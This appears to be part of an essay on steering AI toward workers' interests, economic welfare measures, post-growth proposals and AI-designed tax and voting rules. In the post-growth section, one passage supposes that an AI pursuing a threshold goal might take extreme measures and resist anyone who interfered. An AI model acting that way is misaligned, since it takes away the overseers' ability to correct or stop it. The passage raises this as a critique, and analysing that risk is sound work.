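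They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The Automator uses cameras and sensors to guide anyone with basic manual skills through a repair, so the airline no longer has to pay for a certified mechanic's training. The Assistant works with a trained mechanic, suggesting tests and filling in forms so that she can take on rarer faults. Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. The Automator lowers mechanics' pay even if airlines hire more of them. The Assistant helps most mechanics, but it lets novices do work that only senior mechanics used to do. Only Liftoff leaves no workers worse off, because hardly anyone maintains spacecraft yet.

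Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds.

| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper | May rise or fall |
| Improves a machine they already use | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall |
| Takes over their tasks | Cable-laying robot | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
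| Creates new tasks | Fibre optics | Rises |

A better hand tool can leave its user worse off. Suppose an electrician lays 100 metres of cable a day at 2 a metre and earns 200. A new tool then lets her and every other electrician lay twice as much. If the price falls to 1.20 a metre, she earns 240 a day, but if it falls to 0.80, she earns 160.

In the past, new tasks have done the most to offset automation. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. However, the new tasks did not always go to the people who had lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mostly removed factory and office jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and required more education. Acemoglu and colleagues also distinguish new kinds of work from more jobs of existing kinds. Amazon created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024,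 mostly in warehouses and delivery, but many people already had the skills for them, so the pay was low.

The same software can belong to several kinds at once, depending on how an employer uses it. Empowerment Companion is an assistant for cleaners, developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It explains how to remove a grease stain and checks by camera that the job is finished. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two apps differ little technically. They call Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker because it is meant to support workers' autonomy, but they admit that they cannot predict whether employers will use it the way Amazon uses Flex.

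### Why firms might replace too much

In his influential 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued against designing machines to imitate people. The title refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. A machine that closely imitates workers can substitute for them, which weakens their bargaining position. The trap is that as workers lose economic power, they also lose the political power to change course. The argument about gradual disempowerment extends this reasoning. If a machine instead does what people cannot, workers remain necessary and can insist on a share of the gains.

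This explains why replacement might be bad for workers, but not why firms would choose it when helping workers is more productive. Acemoglu and colleagues offer an explanation based on rents, which are pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm's workers produce goods worth 100 and earn 50, because only they know how to make the product. They would earn 30 elsewhere. A new system makes these workers easy to replace but lowers output to 92.

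| | Output | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hard to replace | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Staff easy to replace | 92 | 30 | 62 |

The firm adopts the technology because its owners gain 12, even though the staff lose 20 and the combined total falls by 8. Both sides would do better if the firm kept the old system and the staff accepted 35, which would leave a profit of 65. But the staff cannot easily promise not to ask for more once the threat of adoption has gone. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) derives the same incentive in a formal model.

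Taxes also encourage firms to replace workers with machines. If a worker costs 100 and a machine that does the same job costs 110, the worker is the cheaper choice for society. But with a tax of 25 on the worker and 5 on the machine, the firm would pay 125 for the worker and 115 for the machine, so it buys the machine. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, developers have their own reasons to favour replacement. Leading AI companies already know how to sell automation to large firms, start-ups build what those firms will buy, and many researchers see a machine that exceeds all human abilities as the field's highest goal.

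It is unclear how much these failures distort investment. Acemoglu and colleagues say that no authoritative estimates exist and describe their assessment as informal. In the Hamilton Project edition, they say that the failures lead to systematic underinvestment in pro-worker AI. In the National Bureau of Economic Research edition, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they say only that the failures "may lead to underinvestment", which fits the evidence better.

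### Steering innovation

Korinek and Stiglitz ask what a government should do about technology if it cares about how income is divided. They first consider a planner who can move money between people freely. She should pick the technology that produces the most and share out the proceeds, so she has no reason to protect anyone's job for the sake of income. They then consider a planner who cannot transfer money. She can affect incomes only through her choice of technology, which determines what labour and capital earn.

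Her best policy is a tax on each technology (or a subsidy, if the number is negative):

tax ∝ −Σ (effect on the earnings of factor h) × Cov(amount of h a person owns, value to her of extra income).

The sum runs over the factors of production, such as labour and capital. The covariance is positive for a factor owned mainly by the people who need money most, which is usually labour. A technology that raises wages is therefore subsidised, and one that lowers them is taxed.

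In a small example, total welfare is the sum of the logarithms of two people's incomes. A technology that replaces the worker produces 100, of which the worker gets 20. One that assists the worker produces 97, of which the worker gets 30.

| Policy | Worker | Owner | Total income | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing technology | 20 | 80 | 100 | 7.38 |
| Assisting technology | 30 | 67 | 97 | 7.61 |
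| Replacing, with a transfer that loses nothing | 30 | 70 | 100 | 7.65 |
| Replacing, with a transfer that loses half | 30 | 60 | 90 | 7.50 |

A competitive market picks the first row. Steering improves on that outcome, but a costless transfer is better still. Under the assisting technology, the owner gives up 13 and the worker gains 10, so steering wastes 3 of the 13, about 23 per cent. If taxes and benefits waste less than that, the government should let the machines replace people and redistribute the money. In the 2026 version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering is worth more where social safety nets are less efficient. They add that the value of steering rises as technology makes labour less valuable, until a threshold beyond which it falls and redistribution should take over.

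According to the theory, a planner who wants higher wages should improve machines if machines and workers depend on each other strongly enough. In a bakery with too few ovens, faster bakers would only wait longer for an oven, while better ovens would make another baker worth hiring. The effect on jobs also depends on demand. If baking becomes twice as fast and people eat no more bread, the bakery needs half as many bakers. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* turns these results into questions about any innovation: whether it complements workers, how much of its value goes to labour, how far demand grows when the price falls, and how well off the affected workers already are.

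Acemoglu and colleagues suggest starting with health care and education, where governments already do much of the spending. American public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion health spending in 2023, and public money covers 92 per cent of school spending. Officials could use this money to buy tools that help nurses and teachers take on harder work. The researchers also propose more equal taxes on labour and equipment, tighter merger control and legal protection for workers whose expertise trains an AI system.

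### Cheaper goods, bad guesses and better taxes

Replacement has helped consumers for two centuries, and most consumers are workers too, as Acemoglu and colleagues accept. They refuse to call ride-hailing pro-worker because it lowered drivers' pay, but they note that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018. Most of today's drivers could not have entered the old trade.

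Whether cheaper rides justify lower pay for drivers depends on how gains and losses are added up. Suppose 1,000 drivers each lose 5,000 of a 30,000 income, while a million riders with incomes of 60,000 each save 10. In money, the riders gain twice what the drivers lose. With logarithmic utility, the drivers' loss (182) slightly exceeds the riders' gain (167), because money matters more to people who have less of it and each driver loses a sixth of their income. If each rider paid 5 towards compensating the drivers, everyone would be at least as well off as before, so the consumer's case for replacing drivers is strongest when the drivers are actually compensated.

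A second group of critics doubts that anybody can tell the good technologies from the bad. The economist Joshua Gans complains in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that he doesn't know what the term means and that the paper defining it did not help. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that a technology's effects on jobs are messy and depend on millions of business decisions. Supporters of steering lend these critics some support by judging similar technologies differently. Korinek and Stiglitz cite the navigation system as a technology that complements labour, because it lets people with little knowledge of an area work as drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues count the loss of that same knowledge among the reasons why ride-hailing is *not* pro-worker. Spinning machines would have been even harder to classify, because they first raised the demand for weavers, but weaving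 later moved into factories and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds.

The objection is strong against a tax that depends on how an official classifies each invention. It is much weaker against taxing labour and machines equally, which requires no forecast, or against a hospital trying two tools and keeping the one its nurses use well.

Costinot and Werning (2019), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, give a theoretical reason to prefer redistribution. They find that technological progress is always welcome, and worth as much as in an ideal economy, even if governments can use only limited kinds of tax, though they allow for some tax on robots. Their government can tax both incomes and the firms that use new technology, whereas Korinek and Stiglitz's constrained planner can only steer technology. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which taxes a real government could collect and keep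 collecting. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that voters would sustain very large transfers. They also point out that work gives people identity and meaning, which transfers don't replace and which firms undervalue because the market doesn't price them efficiently.

### What workers say they want

None of these models is based on asking workers. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), including Brynjolfsson, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 tasks that people do on a computer at least once a month. Participants first talked about their jobs. For each task they knew, they then considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing their job before rating it.

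One question asked how much they would want an AI system to do the task completely for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Another used a scale of human involvement:

- H1: the AI system handles the task alone.
- H2: it needs a little human input to do its best.
- H3: person and machine are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: it needs human input to succeed.
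- H5: it cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Workers leaned towards automation, with an average rating above 3, for 46.1 per cent of tasks. Only 7.1 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.2 per cent averaged 2 or less. In arts, design and media, workers leaned towards automation for only 17.1 per cent of tasks. One participant wanted help with tedious workflow but "no content creation". Equal partnership was the most commonly desired level of human involvement in 47 of the 104 occupations. For 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than a panel of 52 AI experts thought necessary.

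Shao and colleagues then compared what workers wanted with where investment went. They used a language model to match start-ups backed by Y Combinator, an American investor, to the tasks their products might perform. Of the matches, 41.0 per cent were to tasks that workers had little desire to automate. But the number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the tasks workers wanted automated and the rest, so investors seem to be ignoring workers' wishes rather than opposing them.

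The answers are an imperfect guide to policy. The most common reason for wanting automation, chosen in 69 per cent of favourable responses, was that it would free up time for high-value work. This assumes that workers would keep the time, but an employer might use it to cut staff, and the main question left out who would benefit. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have hidden their views for fear of losing their jobs or being watched, and that others may not know what AI can do. The experts' ratings of feasibility date from early 2025 and must now understate what AI systems can do, so machines can probably now do some tasks that seemed out of reach then and that workers would rather keep.

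O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared job satisfaction and meaning across 417 occupations, using surveys by the pay-data company Payscale, with two estimates of those occupations' exposure to automation. On the 2013 estimates, more exposed jobs tended to be less satisfying. On the 2023 estimates, which cover language models and include teachers and therapists among the exposed, the relationship weakens or even reverses.

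Part of the reversal may come from a change in what was estimated. The 2013 estimates were of whether machines could take over an occupation, while those from 2023 were of how many of its tasks a language model could speed up, whether or not the worker stays. The occupational averages also don't show what Shao and colleagues measured. For example, a teacher may love explaining fractions and be delighted to hand over the attendance records, but both tasks count towards her exposure.

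### Jobs in 2026

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In 2025 they used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow workers of different ages. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Their August 2026 update finds no widespread displacement, but employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

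A relative gap doesn't measure how many jobs have been lost. The gap would be 19 per cent if exposed employment fell from 100 to 89 while other employment grew from 100 to 110, but also if exposed employment stayed at 100 while other employment grew to about 123.

Several other changes affected young office workers at the same time. Interest rates rose steeply from 2022, technology companies cut staff they had hired during the pandemic, and an American tax change made software development more expensive. The 2025 study compared workers within the same firms, which rules out explanations that affect a whole firm equally, and its result held when technology companies were excluded. Congress also reversed the tax change for domestic research in 2025, yet the reported gap is now larger, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable. But firms that want to save money often stop hiring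 juniors first, and some managers may have frozen recruitment because they expect AI to do the work soon rather than because it already does. It is hard to distinguish these motives from actual replacement using payroll records.

The 2025 study also found the losses mainly where people used AI to carry out tasks, not where they used it for assistance. This supports the distinction between replacing and augmenting, at least for beginners. The finding also raises a problem about training, because today's junior staff are the experts of the 2040s. A firm that trains them bears the cost, while a rival may hire them afterwards, so each firm may spend less on beginners and hope that others will train them. Neither kind of tool solves this problem by itself.

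### Three ways to specify the goal

A law, a collective agreement or a buyer of software could state the goal for work in terms of tasks, consent or income.

| Specification | Example of a rule | What it leaves out even if everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|
| By task | A doctor must read every scan | Tasks that nobody has invented yet |
| By workers' consent | The staff must approve a new tool | Customers, apprentices and people looking for work |
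| By income | Wages must be at least 60 per cent of a firm's value added | Whether the work is interesting or closely watched |

A hospital could satisfy the first rule by having one doctor approve 500 machine readings in an eight-hour day, which leaves her just under a minute for each. The Automator would comply with a rule that a human must perform every aircraft repair, because a person still turns the screwdriver. Rewarding firms for creating new tasks would encourage them to invent job titles.

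Consent is harder to fake, but an employer can make it a condition of being hired, or ask for it before revealing what will happen to pay. Even an honest vote can approve a tool that lowers workers' total pay. If a tool raises the pay of 60 junior mechanics by 2,000 each and lowers that of 40 senior ones by 5,000 each, it wins the vote, but the mechanics' total pay falls by 80,000. Workers can also misuse a veto. For decades, American doctors' leaders have resisted letting nurse practitioners do more, although nurse practitioners can handle many of the tasks in question.

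The income rule looks the most objective but may be the easiest to game. Value added is what a firm's sales bring in after it has paid its suppliers, and the labour share is the part of it that goes to wages. Suppose a firm with value added of 100 and wages of 60 just meets the rule, then automates and cuts wages to 40. If it owns the machines, its labour share falls to 40 per cent and it fails. If it leases them from a sister company for 35, its value added drops to 65, so its labour share is 40/65, or 62 per cent, and it passes. A rule about average wages is no better, because a firm can raise its average by dismissing its lowest-paid workers. Statistics for a whole economy largely avoid these tricks, and they show a real fall in labour's share of value added in American manufacturing, from 74 per cent in 1981 to 46 per cent in 2016. Governments can use that figure as a warning, but it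 gives employers little guidance because no single firm controls it.

Consent seems the best starting point for a particular workplace because it lets people object to harms that nobody listed beforehand, but it needs support from the other two. An airline and its mechanics could agree that the Assistant recommends and the mechanic decides, and that the airline publishes pay and staffing every year so the mechanics can see what they agreed to. The mechanics would vote in secret, and senior mechanics who stood to lose could negotiate compensation first. An update that turned the Assistant into the Automator would count as a new tool and need a new vote. Passengers and would-be apprentices would still need somebody to speak for them.

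## What objective could be set for a whole economy?

An airline can negotiate with its mechanics over a single tool, but a government sets taxes, benefits and regulations for everyone at once, so it needs a way to judge whether a change leaves people better off. The most commonly cited figure is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period. Statisticians count only final goods so that they don't count the flour in a loaf of bread twice.

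### What GDP measures and leaves out

GDP shows whether an economy is growing or shrinking, and roughly how much a government could raise in taxes. But it records what people pay for, not what they gain. Suppose two parents each look after their own child. If each instead pays the other 100 to look after the other's child, GDP rises by 200, even though the same two adults still look after the same two children. If a dye works pollutes a river and the town hires a firm to clean it, GDP includes the cleaning but leaves out the damage to the river.

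GDP also doesn't show who gets the income. It excludes unpaid work such as caring for relatives (United Nations, 2026), and the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP adds in *Counting What Counts* (2026) that it doesn't capture free digital services well. In Northern America, GDP per person grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, but healthy life expectancy stagnated in the early 2010s and began to fall before the pandemic. Simon Kuznets, who helped design national income accounts, had warned decades earlier that such figures are a poor guide to a nation's welfare.

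No government simply maximises GDP, which would mean abolishing public holidays, discouraging retirement and mining national parks. New Zealand and Ireland have drawn up wellbeing budgets, and Britain tracks 59 indicators of wellbeing, according to the United Nations (2026). However, the expert group notes that international institutions still use GDP to classify countries, allocate cheap loans and judge whether a government can carry its debts. A finance minister may therefore have to care about GDP even if her voters want something else.

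### Three policies and a welfare function

Suppose a government must choose between three policies for a society of three people. Their incomes would be (10, 20, 120) under policy A, (18, 24, 90) under B and (14, 40, 90) under C.

| Measure | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 150 | 132 | 144 | A |
| Sum of the logarithms of incomes | 10.09 | 10.57 | 10.83 | C |
| Lowest income | 10 | 18 | 14 | B |

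A has the highest total income, which is close to what GDP measures. C has the highest sum of the logarithms of incomes, a measure that gives more weight to gains by poorer people. Only B meets a rule that everyone must have at least 15. As with Ann and Bob's road and clinic, the best policy depends on the measure chosen.

The first two measures are social welfare functions, and they belong to one family:

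W = Σ x^(1 − η)/(1 − η), or Σ ln x when η = 1.

Here x is a person's income and η (eta) sets how quickly extra money loses value as income rises. At η = 0, an extra pound is worth the same to everyone. At η = 1 it is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, at η = 2 four times as much, and at η = 3 eight times as much. Policy A ranks first at η = 0, C at 1 and, very narrowly, at 2, and B at 3. So people who agree on this formula can still disagree about the policy if they choose different values of η.

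To apply the formula, a government needs everyone's income after taxes and benefits, including income that rich people hide and income that poor people earn informally. It also needs a value for η, which can't be calculated from income data because someone has to decide how much inequality matters.

The typical failure of a welfare function is to justify hurting a person who is already badly off. Moving from B to C takes 4 from the poorest person and gives 16 to the middle one. With logarithms, the poorest person loses 0.25 and the middle one gains 0.51, so the function ranks C above B.

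An objective based on people's reported life satisfaction instead of income would take account of health, loneliness and unpaid care. But two people who both answer 7 out of 10 may not be equally well off, and Sen warned that some may report being satisfied because they have adjusted to having little. A government judged on the answers also has a reason to influence them, like the suppliers who coax their customers before a survey.

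### A dashboard of indicators

The alternative with the most political support is to publish several measures side by side. In May 2026, the expert group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, after UN member states had asked for a limited set that would complement GDP. It has four parts:

- **Foundational principles** cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet. The indicators include deaths in conflict and greenhouse gas emissions.
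- **Current wellbeing** includes household income, healthy life expectancy, time spent on unpaid care, loneliness and air pollution.
- **Equity and inclusion** includes poverty, the gap between men's and women's hourly pay, and the share of wealth that the richest 1 per cent own.
- **Sustainability and resilience** tracks what a society passes on, such as its machines, skills, trust and natural environment.

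The last part addresses a weakness of GDP. A country that fells a forest and sells the timber adds to its GDP, although it has less forest left. If it spent the proceeds on factories, the total money value of its assets could still hide the loss. The group therefore wants separate indicators for planetary limits as well as accounts of natural wealth.

Close to half the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set for 2030, so many countries already collect some of the data, but the rest will take work. Several indicators are two to four years out of date, while GDP appears every quarter. Figures on violence by partners exist for nearly 80 per cent of countries, but only for 2018. In July 2026, Mexico reported that it had mapped 21 of the 31 indicators. The group accepts that some wrongs, such as torture, cannot be meaningfully reduced to a number.

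Dashboards typically fail because they don't settle a choice between policies. A dashboard might show total income, the lowest income and the Gini index, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has nearly everything. The Gini index is 0.49 under policy A, 0.36 under B and 0.35 under C. Each policy would come first on one of the three indicators, so a minister could defend whichever she already preferred by citing the indicator on which it came first.

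The expert group considered adding a single headline number but could not agree on one. One option was to adjust household income per person for inequality. A simple version multiplies average income by 1 minus the Gini index, which gives 25.6 for A, 28.0 for B and 31.1 for C. But the group also lists the Atkinson index as a possible measure of inequality, which contains the same η as the welfare function and would put B first with η at 3. The other option would also lower a country's score for poor health or a bad environment, but for most such things nobody has yet estimated weights that reflect what people care about.

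Governments remain divided too. According to a paper the UN circulated in September 2026, after more than 160 submissions, some want no headline number, others want a few, and others want a single index. Negotiations on a General Assembly resolution are still to come. Bizikova and Adhikari found the same split when they reviewed published reactions to the report. Some commentators think GDP will keep its influence until an equally simple rival exists, while others think a single figure would defeat the purpose. Both views seem right, which is a reason to expect GDP and the dashboard to coexist for a long time.

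### Thresholds and the Doughnut

A government can also set thresholds, as in the rule that everyone must have at least 15. This is satisficing for a whole society. The government then has to find out who falls below each threshold, and these people are often the hardest to survey because they may have no address or papers.

A small change in the line can change the decision. With a minimum of 14, both B and C pass, and the government needs another rule to choose between them. With a minimum of 20, all three fail. Counting the people below the line doesn't help much. A and C each leave one person below 15, so they get the same count, even though her income is 10 under A and 14 under C. A government judged on this count gains most by helping people just short of the line and least by helping the poorest.

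The best-known set of thresholds is the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut. The inner ring marks a social foundation of needs such as health, education and energy, below which nobody should fall. The outer ring marks an ecological ceiling, with limits on climate change, water use, land conversion and other pressures on the planet. The aim is to live between the two. Nature's *End GDP mania* (2025) describes a version by Andrew Fanning and Raworth with 35 social and ecological indicators.

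The thresholds are not interchangeable, so a country cannot make up for a shortage of clean water with extra schooling, or for a damaged climate with higher pay. This protects each need, but the Doughnut has no rule for which shortfall to reduce first when a society cannot meet all the thresholds together. O'Neill and three co-authors reported in 2018 that no country met its citizens' basic needs at a level of resource use that the whole world could sustain.

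### The post-growth argument

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* bases a wider programme on satisficing. O'Neill and colleagues argue that researchers cannot expect to align AI with human wellbeing while the economy around it is aimed at growth. They work from post-growth economics, which criticises the pursuit of GDP growth in rich countries for three main reasons: economic activity depends closely on energy and materials, extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met, and growth there has been slowing anyway.

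They argue that competition for profit pushes AI companies to develop systems quickly, replace workers and use more resources, while safety and fairness come second. Better technology alone doesn't solve this because of the rebound effect, in which people use more of something once it becomes more efficient. If a data centre halves the energy it needs for each answer and people then ask for three times as many answers, its energy use rises by 50%.

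O'Neill and colleagues therefore propose caps on resources, for example on the energy that data centres may use. If energy use were capped at its original level, the data centre could provide at most twice as many answers as before. They also suggest a tax on energy, but a tax fixes the price and leaves total use uncertain. Under a cap, someone must still decide who gets to use the energy. If the government auctions the permits, an advertising company may outbid a hospital.

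They would also change who controls the technology. AI laboratories could become non-profit bodies or part of an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and citizens' assemblies could help make policy. To replace lost work, they prefer guaranteed jobs in areas such as care and environmental restoration, because a basic income alone might leave people without a purpose.

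Finally, they want developers to prioritise tools over agents. By a tool they mean a specialised system that a person uses on a particular problem, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. An agent makes decisions on people's behalf. They connect this preference to Illich's convivial tools and to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. The distinction is useful because a tool leaves the decision with a person. But if a clerk approves every recommendation without reading it, the tool is in effect making the decisions, as an agent would. Forgoing agents also means that people must do tedious tasks themselves, such as telephoning thirty restaurants.

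The programme addresses harms that a better-aligned assistant would not remove, such as the pollution from the dye works. Its account of how AI systems get their goals is less convincing. O'Neill and colleagues warn that developing very capable AI in a growth economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. But developers train their systems on text, human ratings and completed tasks, not GDP. The pressure for growth acts on the companies, so the danger is real but less direct.

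They also think that a machine told to bring humanity into the Doughnut would be much safer than one told to maximise GDP. It would at least have no reason to produce without limit. But a threshold limits only the amount the machine aims for, and not the effort it puts into making sure of reaching it. If it tried to make certain that everyone had enough water, it might take extreme measures to raise the probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and resist anyone who interfered.

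The most serious economic objection is that growth pays for reducing poverty. If three people have incomes of 5, 6 and 10, sharing cannot bring them all up to 15, because that would take 45 and they have 21 in total. By the World Bank's count, the number of people in extreme poverty in China fell by close to 800 million over four decades of rapid growth. Although the expert group wants to look beyond GDP, it credits growth with helping governments pay for schools and health systems. Post-growth economists can answer that they are criticizing growth in rich countries, where the total is already large enough to share. This answers much of the objection, but poorer countries sell goods to richer ones, and redistribution is politically harder when nobody's income is rising.

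Another dispute is over whether economies can grow while using fewer resources, which economists call decoupling. Suppose a country wants to cut its emissions by 5 per cent a year. If its economy doesn't grow, emissions per unit of GDP must fall by 5 per cent a year. If it grows by 2 per cent a year, they must fall by about 6.9 per cent a year, which is harder but not impossible.

The evidence partly supports both sides. Jefim Vogel, one of O'Neill's co-authors, found with Jason Hickel in 2023 that eleven rich countries had cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew. But at the rates they had achieved, those countries would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95 per cent. The expert group likewise says that growth and carbon emissions have separated in parts of the world, but not fast enough. Optimists expect cheap solar power and batteries to speed this up,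 and past rates can't show whether they are right. Cutting carbon emissions is also easier than cutting the use of land and metals, because a country can replace coal with solar power but can't do without land or metals.

O'Neill and colleagues have not tested their central claim that AI would be safer in a post-growth economy. They name two economic models that include social and environmental effects and could be used to study this claim. They also suggest that very capable AI could help a democracy allocate goods by need instead of price, because the calculations would no longer be too difficult. This addresses only part of Hayek's case against planning, which concerned collecting people's knowledge as well as calculating with it.

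People also have to choose the thresholds, as the example of the three policies shows. Scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon will cause, but they cannot determine how much warming is acceptable or how large a home a person needs. O'Neill and colleagues propose that communities decide together what is enough, so their programme depends on a way of making collective decisions.

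### Rules chosen by the people affected

The fourth candidate starts with a decision procedure in which the people affected choose the rules. It needs no common scale of welfare, but it needs a list of who is affected and a way for them to take part. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, documented communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations under rules they made themselves. O'Neill and colleagues recommend her approach for AI. The comparison is imperfect, because villagers who share a pasture can see whose cows are on it, while the users of an AI model are spread across the world and cannot see who is misusing it.

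If the three people in the example vote for whichever policy gives them more, B and C each defeat A by two votes to one. Between B and C, the poorest person votes for B and the middle one for C. The richest receives 90 either way, so the deciding vote belongs to someone with nothing at stake, who could sell it. A majority can also vote to take from a minority, and children, foreigners and future generations have no vote. Arrow's theorem shows that no ranked voting rule can meet a few basic fairness conditions at once when there are three or more options.

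### A tax schedule learned in simulation

Two groups of researchers have tried having machines design economic rules, one by maximising a welfare function and the other by winning votes.

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues built a small simulated economy in which four workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. The workers differ in skill, so some learn to specialise in building while others sell them materials. Each learns by trial and error to maximise a utility that rises with after-tax income and falls with effort. A separate program, the planner, sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers.

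The planner also learns by trial and error. Its main objective is equality multiplied by productivity, where equality is 1 minus the Gini index and productivity is the workers' total income. The three policies above would score 77, 84 and 93 on this measure, so the planner would choose C.

Training both levels at once is unstable, because the best tax and the workers' best behaviour each shift when the other changes. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes gradually. They compared the result with no tax, a version of the American federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax.

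The learned schedule scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez formula on the product of equality and productivity. Compared with no tax, it raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. In the revised paper of the same title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) also tested a ten-worker economy and another objective, an average of workers' utilities that gives more weight to those who earn less.

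| Gain over the Saez formula, 2021 | Four workers | Ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Weighted average utility | 8% | 2% |

In an economy where each worker makes only one decision, the planner's taxes nearly matched those from the Saez formula, which is a good check on the method. In the richer economy, the formula goes wrong because it assumes that people respond to taxes independently. When the planner raised the rate on high incomes, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorest workers earned less even though the higher rate didn't apply to them. A standard estimate of how strongly earnings respond to tax was 0.87, but the formula worked best when the researchers set it to about 3.

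The simulated workers also learned, without being taught, to avoid tax by timing their income. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 of income and 20 per cent above that. Someone who earns 100 in each of two years pays 80 in total. If she earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next, she pays 60. Even with this avoidance, the planner's tax schedule did better than the others.

The choice of objective also mattered here. The Saez formula always did better than the American schedule on weighted utility, but often did worse on the product of equality and productivity. With ten workers, the planner learned different taxes for the two objectives. Its schedules set the highest rates on middle incomes, and Zheng and colleagues could not give an intuitive explanation for them.

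In 2020 the researchers also tested one learned schedule on people, who played for real money in groups of four. They ran 125 games with participants from an online marketplace and excluded 14 with very low output. The learned schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, losing the advantage it had in simulation. It did better on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players. The researchers had also made the test simpler than the simulation by removing trading. Some players spent their time trapping others in corners, and none of the tax formulas had accounted for this behavior.

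Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready to be used as real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen welfare function and on the assumption that people respond only in ways the simulation includes. Real taxpayers can also move abroad, hire accountants or vote the government out. A follow-up on pandemic policy, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), likewise calls itself a proof of concept and does not endorse using its learned policies.

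The more recent *LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, replaces the workers with up to a hundred language models that simulate people with incomes and backgrounds drawn from American census data. Its planner, also a language model, improved on the Saez formula in simulation. The workers are more varied in this design, but another simulation cannot show whether language models respond to a tax as real workers would.

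### A sharing rule that players voted for

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind avoided choosing a welfare function by training a system to find the rule that most players would vote for.

Four people play an investment game. One starts each round with 10 coins, and the other three often start with fewer. Everyone decides how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent before a rule divides it among them. Suppose the other three have 4 coins each and contribute them all, while the richest player contributes 5 of her 10. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2. The table shows what each player would have at the end under three rules that people might propose.

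| Rule for dividing the fund | Richest player | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin she contributes, so she does better by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in. Under the last rule, the richest player would do better to keep all ten coins, and without her contribution the others would end up with 6.4. A rule that wins votes has to favour the poorer players while still giving the richest a reason to contribute.

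Koster and colleagues recorded people playing and voting, and trained neural networks to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played for money under the learned rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to use for a further round. The learned rule won a majority against each of the three rules in the table. It also beat the choices of human referees whom the researchers had paid to win votes.

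Like the last rule in the table, this one rewarded players for how much they gave relative to what they had. But it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It therefore reduced the initial inequality and punished free riders.

This is better evidence of consent than the AI Economist offers, because real people chose the rule after living under it for a few minutes. But a system rewarded for votes has no reason to protect anyone whose vote it doesn't need, and in this game up to three of the four players start out poorer than the fourth. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority and say they are not proposing government by AI. The players were also strangers with only a small payment at stake. In a real economy they would have jobs, children and debts, and some would own newspapers that could influence how the others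 vote.

In 2025, Koster and colleagues published a follow-up in *Nature Communications* about a shared resource that can run out. Players receive an allocation from a common pool and decide how much to give back, and what they return grows. This time the system maximised the players' total gains instead of their votes. It learned to allocate generously when the pool was full and to temporarily give less to people who had returned little. In games with real people, its allocations produced a larger surplus than the standard rules tested, and the players gained roughly equally.

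The researchers then studied what the system was doing and wrote a simpler rule they could explain. It performed about as well, and players liked it better.
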